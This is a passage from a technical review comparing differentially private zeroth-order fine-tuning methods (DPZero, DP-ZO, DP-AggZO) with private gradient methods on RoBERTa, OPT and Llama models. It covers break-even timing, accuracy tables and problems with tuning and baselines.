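The factor of 3.8 is probably too favourable to the zeroth-order method, because "convergence" means only that a method's own accuracy has stabilised. Backpropagation stabilised at 94.2% and the zeroth-order method at 73.6%, so the table does not show how long zeroth-order training would take to reach 94%, if it could. The zeroth-order method in the table did not use a prompt; MeZO, which did, reached 80.5%.

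Panchal and colleagues also report that checkpointed backpropagation converged 21% to 35% faster than the alternatives in elapsed time. The figures for the news task imply a much larger advantage, since 5.8 times as many steps at two-thirds of the time each would make the zeroth-order run almost four times as long. The reported range may cover other tasks and methods.

They describe the methods' memory use as comparable, but on this task checkpointed backpropagation used 11.7 GB and the zeroth-order method used 6.0 GB. An 8 GB device could run only the zeroth-order method. On a larger GPU, checkpointed backpropagation uses 5.7 GB more memory but finishes much sooner and reaches higher accuracy.

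Newer zeroth-order methods reduce the number of steps. *Towards Fast LLM Fine-tuning through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations* (2025) introduces P-GAP, which chooses directions likely to line up with the gradient. On RoBERTa-large, P-GAP reached MeZO's final loss in 5.25 times fewer steps on SST-2 and 3.3 times fewer on SNLI. On OPT-2.7B, it cut the time to reach a given loss by 40%, or about an hour.

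If a similar reduction in steps were possible on the news task and each step took the same time, zeroth-order training would come close to the speed of checkpointed backpropagation, though it would still have to reach the same accuracy. A differentially private version would also have to protect the choice of directions.

### A break-even calculation

Let t₁ and t₀ be the time per step of the first-order and zeroth-order methods, and T₁ and T₀ the number of steps each needs to reach the same score. The zeroth-order run is faster if

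T₀/T₁ < t₁/t₀.

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, the largest number of zeroth-order steps per first-order step at which the zeroth-order run is no slower than the first-order run. Multiplying each step time by the number of GPUs gives the comparison in GPU-hours instead of elapsed time.

| Comparison | t₁ (seconds) | t₀ (seconds) | Break-even ratio | Ratio of steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
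| RoBERTa-large, DP-AdamW, software by Li and colleagues | 2.12 | 0.347 | 6.1 | 10 |
| RoBERTa-large, DP-LoRA, software by Li and colleagues | 1.05 | 0.347 | 3.0 | 10 |
| RoBERTa-large, DP-LoRA, software by Yu, Naik and colleagues | 0.332 | 0.347 | 0.96 | 10 |
| OPT-13B, DP-SGD and the shorter DP-ZO run | 72 | 1.44 | 50 | 50 |
| OPT-13B, DP-SGD and the main DP-ZO run | 72 | 1.44 | 50 | 375 |

In the third row, the break-even ratio is below 1, so DPZero would have to finish in fewer steps than LoRA to be faster.

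For another model, the calculation goes like this:

1. Choose the batch sizes, and run about 100 steps of each method on the GPU and texts of the real run. Record the average time per step.
2. Divide the first-order time by the zeroth-order time to get the break-even ratio.
3. Multiply the ratio by the number of steps that the first-order method needs. The result is the longest zeroth-order run that is no slower.
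4. Test on similar public data whether the zeroth-order method reaches the same score within that number of steps, with the noise set for the intended ε and δ.

Suppose private LoRA takes 8 seconds per step and needs 300 steps to reach a given score, while DP-ZO takes 0.8 seconds per step. DP-ZO's steps are 10 times faster, so both runs take 40 minutes if DP-ZO reaches the same score in 3,000 steps. If it needs 20,000 steps, it takes about 4.4 hours.

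Without timings, the arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the break-even ratio:

cB₁ / (2KB₀).

Here B₁ and B₀ are the batch sizes, K is the number of directions per step and c is the number of units per example for the first-order method. For OPT-13B with LoRA, c = 2, B₁ = 64, B₀ = 16 and K = 1, which gives a ratio of 4. The measured ratio was 50 because DP-SGD took 12.5 times as long for the same arithmetic. With efficient private software, the ratio should be closer to 4.

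The calculation assumes that both methods train the same model. If memory is too limited for that, the alternative to a slow zeroth-order run may be backpropagation on a smaller model. Katti and colleagues compared these options on BoolQ, without differential privacy and with an estimated memory budget of about 17 GB. They trained GPT-2 medium with backpropagation, and Llama-2 7B and 13B with MeZO. MeZO learned more slowly at first, but after about two hours on an H100 GPU it reached around 82% accuracy, while backpropagation was still below 75%. LoRA with checkpointing would let backpropagation train a larger model than GPT-2 medium in the same memory, so MeZO might overtake it later or not at all.

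## Accuracy compared with private gradient methods

Private zeroth-order fine-tuning is about as accurate as private fine-tuning with gradients when the task is easy and there are about 1,000 training examples. It is less accurate on harder tasks and larger datasets, by seven to nine points in some tests.

### The cost of giving up gradients and the cost of privacy

DPZero is less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning because it doesn't use gradients and because it clips and adds noise for privacy. The drop in accuracy from AdamW to MeZO measures the effect of giving up gradients, and the drop from MeZO to DPZero measures the effect of privacy. For training with gradients, the drop from AdamW to DP-AdamW measures the effect of privacy.

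Zhang and colleagues tested all four methods on RoBERTa-large with 512 training examples per class. The table gives their accuracies at ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵, averaged over three random samples of training data. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the task is to judge whether one text follows from another.

| Task | AdamW | MeZO | DPZero | DP-AdamW | Cost of giving up gradients | Cost of privacy, DPZero | Cost of privacy, DP-AdamW |
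|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| SST-5 | 56.6 | 50.8 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| SNLI | 86.4 | 80.4 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| MNLI | 81.4 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 12.2 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| RTE | 83.6 | 72.8 | 71.9 | 77.3 | 10.8 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| TREC | 95.9 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 89.9 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 6.0 |

On MNLI, DPZero scores 14 points below non-private AdamW. Giving up gradients accounts for 12.2 of those points and privacy for the other 1.8. Privacy lowers AdamW's score more, by 5.1 points, but DP-AdamW still scores 8.9 points higher than DPZero.

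On SST-2, MeZO is almost as accurate as AdamW. Adding privacy reduces accuracy less for DPZero than for DP-AdamW, so DPZero scores slightly higher, but the standard error of DP-AdamW's score is 1.2 points, so the two are effectively tied.

DPZero is less accurate than DP-AdamW on average across the six tasks, but the gap narrows with stronger privacy, from 3.2 points at ε = 6 to 2.2 points at ε = 2. For someone considering DPZero, private LoRA is a more natural alternative than DP-AdamW because it needs less memory. At ε = 2, DPZero averages only 0.4 points less than private LoRA. It is ahead on SST-2 and RTE, level on SST-5 and 3.0 points behind on MNLI.

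Privacy reduces DPZero's accuracy surprisingly little, given that in theory noise harms DPZero about as much as it harms private gradient descent. One possible reason is that the MeZO baseline does not clip, and Gollapudi and colleagues found that clipping alone can improve zeroth-order training. Another is that MeZO had not finished training.

### Unfinished training

Zhang and colleagues stopped MeZO after 10,000 steps, but the original experiments on this model ran for 100,000. Bao, Jiang and colleagues, in *Unlocking the Power of Differentially Private Zeroth-order Optimization for Fine-tuning LLMs* (2025), trained MeZO until it converged and reached 79.8% on MNLI. This result lets us divide the 14-point drop into three parts.

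| Method | Accuracy on MNLI | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 81.4 | |
| MeZO, trained to convergence | 79.8 | 1.6 |
| MeZO, stopped after 10,000 steps | 69.2 | 10.6 |
| DPZero, 10,000 steps, ε = 6 | 67.4 | 1.8 |

The score of 79.8 probably comes from a single run, so the size of each part is approximate, but stopping early clearly reduces accuracy far more than either the lack of gradients or the noise.

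The apparent loss of accuracy from privacy therefore depends on how long the non-private baseline runs. Against the baseline score of 79.8, DPZero seems to lose 12.4 points instead of 1.8. Bao and colleagues list DPZero runs of up to 100,000 steps in their hyperparameter search, but 11 of their 12 DPZero scores on RoBERTa are identical to the averages that Zhang and colleagues published, so those 11 probably come from the original 10,000-step runs.

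Published non-private baselines for zeroth-order training of OPT-6.7B on SQuAD vary just as much. Scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. *PACZero* reports 75.2 after 1,000 steps, Zhang and colleagues report 79.7, Bao and colleagues report 83.5 at convergence, and Tang and colleagues report 86.4 with LoRA. Tang and colleagues' private score at ε = 1 is 81.3, higher than two of these non-private scores. A claim that a private method comes within two points of its non-private version therefore means little without the number of training steps.

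A private run can also continue longer, but each step then needs more noise. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the 10.6 points a private run can recover.

### Clipping many directions together

Bao and colleagues recovered most of those points with DP-AggZO, a method that uses many directions per step. They blame DPZero's low accuracy on clipping. Halfway through a DPZero run on MNLI, many examples had slopes (loss differences divided by 2λ) above 200, which is within the range of clipping thresholds that Zhang and colleagues searched.

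Clipping can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose three examples have slopes of 300, −150 and −120, which add up to 30. Clipping each slope at 200 changes the sum to −70, so the weights move the wrong way along u even before the program adds noise.

One step of DP-AggZO goes like this:

1. For each example in the batch, measure the slopes s₁, …, s_K along K random directions.
2. Divide these numbers by K and treat them as one vector. If its length exceeds C, scale it down to length C.
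3. Add up the vectors of all the examples, and add independent noise with standard deviation σC to each of the K entries.
4. Multiply each noisy entry by its direction, add the results, divide by the batch size and take the step.

One example can change the sum of the vectors by at most C regardless of the number of directions, so σ is the same as for DPZero with the same sampling rate and number of steps.

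For an example with gradient g, the vector is typically about ‖g‖/√K long, so the threshold can also shrink as K grows. Bao and colleagues set C = β/√K, where β is the threshold they would use with one direction. The total noise in the update then has a length of about σβ√d, regardless of K.

When K is large, the vector's length hardly varies, whereas a single slope can be anywhere from zero to several times ‖g‖. Clipping the vector therefore works almost like clipping the gradient itself at β, and on average it keeps a fraction min(1, β/‖g‖) of the example's gradient. Clipping a single slope keeps 2Φ(β/‖g‖) − 1, according to the formula by Gollapudi and colleagues. DP-AggZO gains the most when β equals ‖g‖, where these fractions are 100% and 68%. Better clipping can therefore strengthen an example's contribution relative to the noise by at most 46%.

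The table gives results at ε = 6. For RoBERTa-large, the smaller K is 64 and the larger is 256. For OPT-1.3B, they are 16 and 64.

| Model and task | DPZero | DP-AggZO, smaller K | DP-AggZO, larger K | DP-AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 67.4 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, TREC | 87.6 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, SST-2 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| OPT-1.3B, SQuAD | 74.2 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
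| OPT-1.3B, SST-2 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.3 |

DP-AggZO clearly improves on DPZero. It uses no more memory, because it evaluates the directions one after another, but it does much more computation. With the same batch size, 1,000 steps of DP-AggZO take 25.6 times as many forward passes as 10,000 steps of DPZero when K = 256, and 6.4 times as many when K = 64. Bao and colleagues give a lower figure for K = 64, two to three times the computation, because DPZero often needs tens of thousands of steps.

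The extra computation probably explains much of the gain. In theory, using K directions helps about as much as taking K times as many steps, so the K = 256 run is comparable to 256,000 steps with one direction. Its accuracy of 78.2% on MNLI is close to the 79.8% that MeZO reached at convergence. Gollapudi and colleagues also found a gain from clipping single slopes, which is hard to reconcile with clipping as the main problem.

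DP-AggZO's small lead over DP-AdamW is less convincing. As the number of directions grows, DP-AggZO's clipping, noise and average update all approach those of DP-SGD, so this lead is more likely to come from tuning, or from the difference between SGD and AdamW, than from using forward passes.

DP-AggZO leads DP-AdamW by 1.9 points on MNLI, but the two methods were tuned and scored differently. Bao and colleagues searched about 400 combinations of settings for DP-AggZO and reported the best result, mostly from one random seed. They took the DP-AdamW scores for RoBERTa from Zhang and colleagues, who had searched 16 combinations and averaged three seeds. A few of the copied scores are higher than the originals. Bao and colleagues put the standard deviation between seeds at around one point. With that much variation, the best of ten single runs, each with an equally good setting, will on average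 score about 1.5 points above the settings' true accuracy.

### Larger models

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT models of six sizes on 1,000 SQuAD examples at ε = 1. The table gives F1 scores, with a dash where DP-SGD did not fit on their GPU or where they lacked the computing resources for DP-ZO.

| Method | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 30B | 66B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 27.20 | 29.89 | 36.48 | 46.23 | 46.53 | 48.13 |
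| DP-ZO, LoRA | 75.29 | 80.34 | 81.34 | 82.28 | 82.48 | 84.12 |
| DP-SGD, LoRA | 75.39 | 79.42 | 79.53 | 82.14 | – | – |
| DP-ZO, all weights | 72.84 | 77.25 | 79.06 | 82.16 | – | – |
| DP-SGD, all weights | 75.50 | 79.81 | – | – | – | – |
| Zeroth-order without privacy, LoRA | 80.97 | 84.14 | 86.44 | 86.85 | 86.98 | 87.49 |

With LoRA, DP-ZO matches DP-SGD at 1.3 and 13 billion parameters and scores slightly higher between those sizes. When all the weights are trained, DP-SGD scores about 2.6 points higher at the two sizes where Tang and colleagues could run it. DP-ZO took only 10,000 steps in those runs, compared with 75,000 with LoRA, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

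Tang and colleagues conclude that private training lowers scores less in larger models, since the difference between the private and non-private scores falls from 5.7 points at 1.3 billion parameters to 3.4 at 66 billion. The evidence for a steady trend is weak, because the differences for the sizes in between are 3.8, 5.1, 4.6 and 4.5 points, and each private average is uncertain by about half a point.

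The paper also reports that its best DP-ZO result, from the 66-billion-parameter model, is about two points higher than its best DP-SGD result, from the 13-billion-parameter model. The comparison is fair only for someone with the same GPUs and a standard implementation of DP-SGD.

Choosing a better pretrained model helps more than choosing a larger one. Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with about a tenth as many parameters as OPT-66B, scored 68.37 before fine-tuning. At ε = 1, it scored 89.79 with DP-ZO and 89.44 with DP-SGD, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either score.

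Even a small drop in accuracy can remove much of the benefit of fine-tuning. On BoolQ, Zhang and colleagues raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B from 59.4% to 67.4% with non-private MeZO, to 66.8% with DPZero at ε = 6, and to 63.7% with DPZero at ε = 2. The 3.7-point difference between MeZO and DPZero at ε = 2 is almost half of the improvement that MeZO achieved.

### More training data

More training data reduces the accuracy lost to privacy, because it lowers the sampling rate, which allows less noise. Tang and colleagues measured this effect on SQuAD with OPT-13B and LoRA at ε = 1.

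| Training examples | DP-ZO | Zeroth-order without privacy | Cost of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 74.86 | 86.40 | 11.5 |
| 500 | 78.25 | 86.53 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 82.28 | 86.85 | 4.6 |
| 5,000 | 84.29 | 86.92 | 2.6 |

Using twenty times as much data raises the private score by more than nine points and the non-private score by half a point, so almost all the benefit of extra data for DP-ZO comes from the method needing less noise.

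DP-SGD also benefits from lower noise, and its gradients let it learn more from the additional examples. Tang and colleagues compared the methods on small and full versions of two datasets. For QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, they used RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa, at ε = 3. For SST-2, they used OPT-13B with LoRA at ε = 1.

| | QNLI, 1,000 examples | QNLI, 104,743 | SST-2, 1,000 examples | SST-2, 66,849 |
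|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 84.40 | 89.49 | 95.64 | 96.33 |
| Zeroth-order without privacy | 79.85 | 79.99 | 93.69 | 94.84 |
| DP-SGD | 73.27 | 87.40 | 90.25 | 95.07 |
| DP-ZO | 76.19 | 79.85 | 91.19 | 93.00 |
| Cost of giving up gradients | 4.55 | 9.50 | 1.95 | 1.49 |
| Cost of privacy, DP-ZO | 3.66 | 0.14 | 2.50 | 1.84 |
| Cost of privacy, DP-SGD | 11.13 | 2.09 | 5.39 | 1.26 |

On QNLI, DP-ZO is 2.9 points more accurate than DP-SGD with 1,000 training examples, but DP-SGD is ahead with 10,000 (80.54% to 79.28%) and leads by 7.6 points with the full dataset. With the full dataset, privacy barely reduces DP-ZO's accuracy, but the non-private zeroth-order method reaches only 80%. A hundred times as much data improved that method by 0.14 points and SGD by 5.1.

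A likely reason is that most of the error in a zeroth-order step comes from the random direction. More examples reduce overfitting and make each batch more representative, but each step still measures the slope along only one direction. Benefiting from the extra data probably requires many more steps or better directions. Tang and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

The explanation fits SST-2 less well, because the full dataset improved the non-private zeroth-order method by 1.15 points and SGD by only 0.69. DP-SGD overtook DP-ZO mainly because the accuracy it lost to privacy fell by 4.1 points, while DP-ZO's loss fell by only 0.7. DP-ZO needs far less noise with 67 times as much data, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the 1.84 points it still loses. Clipping or an imperfect learning rate may contribute.

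Most experiments with private zeroth-order methods use around 1,000 examples, the range where these methods compare best with DP-SGD. Tang and colleagues argue that datasets of this size are closer to real use and a harder setting for privacy. Earlier papers on private fine-tuning with gradients typically used full datasets.

### Tuning and measurement error

Unequal tuning favours zeroth-order methods in some of these comparisons and private gradient methods in others. Zhang and colleagues tried four learning rates and four clipping thresholds for DP-AdamW but tuned only the clipping threshold for DPZero, so their table may understate DPZero's accuracy.

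Tang and colleagues tuned the two methods more equally and averaged results over five seeds. They used a batch size of 64 for DP-SGD, although they note that it works better with large batches. At ε = 1, however, using all 1,000 examples at every step would reduce the noise on the average gradient only slightly, from about 0.056C to 0.053C.

The size of the test sets also limits precision. Zhang and colleagues tested RoBERTa on 1,000 examples, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The error in a comparison is somewhat smaller when both methods are tested on the same examples. Differences of one or two points between methods are therefore weak evidence, but the gaps of 8.9 points on MNLI and 7.6 on the full QNLI dataset are too large to be due to chance.

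### Tests on newer models

*PACZero* (2026) gives the most recent comparison, which includes DPZero and DP-AggZO on Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. All the runs in the table trained every weight on 1,000 examples, and each private score comes from a single run.

| Method | SST-2 | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| DPZero, ε = 2 | 92.9 | 88.4 |
| DPZero, ε = 6 | 92.8 | 88.5 |
| DP-AggZO with 16 directions, ε = 2 | 93.8 | 88.0 |
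| DP-AggZO with 16 directions, ε = 6 | 92.8 | 87.5 |
| Zeroth-order without privacy | 92.4 | 89.0 |

Scores on each task are within 1.5 points of each other, and weaker privacy does not consistently improve them. The results confirm that private zeroth-order training works on a newer model, but the tasks may be too easy to separate the methods, as SST-2 was for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. The comparison also includes no private gradient method, so it does not show whether DP-SGD would do better.

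*PACZero* also reports that DPZero scored at or near chance on SST-2 with OPT-1.3B for every ε below 1. These runs used DP-AggZO's learning rate, threshold and sampling rate, so the settings may have caused the low scores. Bao and colleagues report 90.3% for DPZero on the same task at ε = 0.5, with RoBERTa-large.

*PACZero*'s own method reached 87.8 on SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B at its strictest level of PAC privacy. This guarantee hides only which half of a known pool of records the run used as its secret training set. Every step still reads the whole pool, and the guarantee does not limit what the model reveals about the pool to someone who doesn't already know it.

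All of these experiments use classification or short-answer questions. The closest to a reasoning task is DROP, which requires some counting or arithmetic on a passage. With OPT-13B at ε = 1, DP-ZO scored 30.3 on DROP, compared with 33.2 without privacy and 14.6 without fine-tuning. DP-SGD ran out of memory, so it has no score.

*Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data* (Gong and Li, 2025) describes earlier private zeroth-order methods as less accurate than DP-SGD and says their evaluation was limited. None of the language model experiments described here covers long-form writing, programming or multi-step reasoning, so the gap to DP-SGD on those tasks is unknown.
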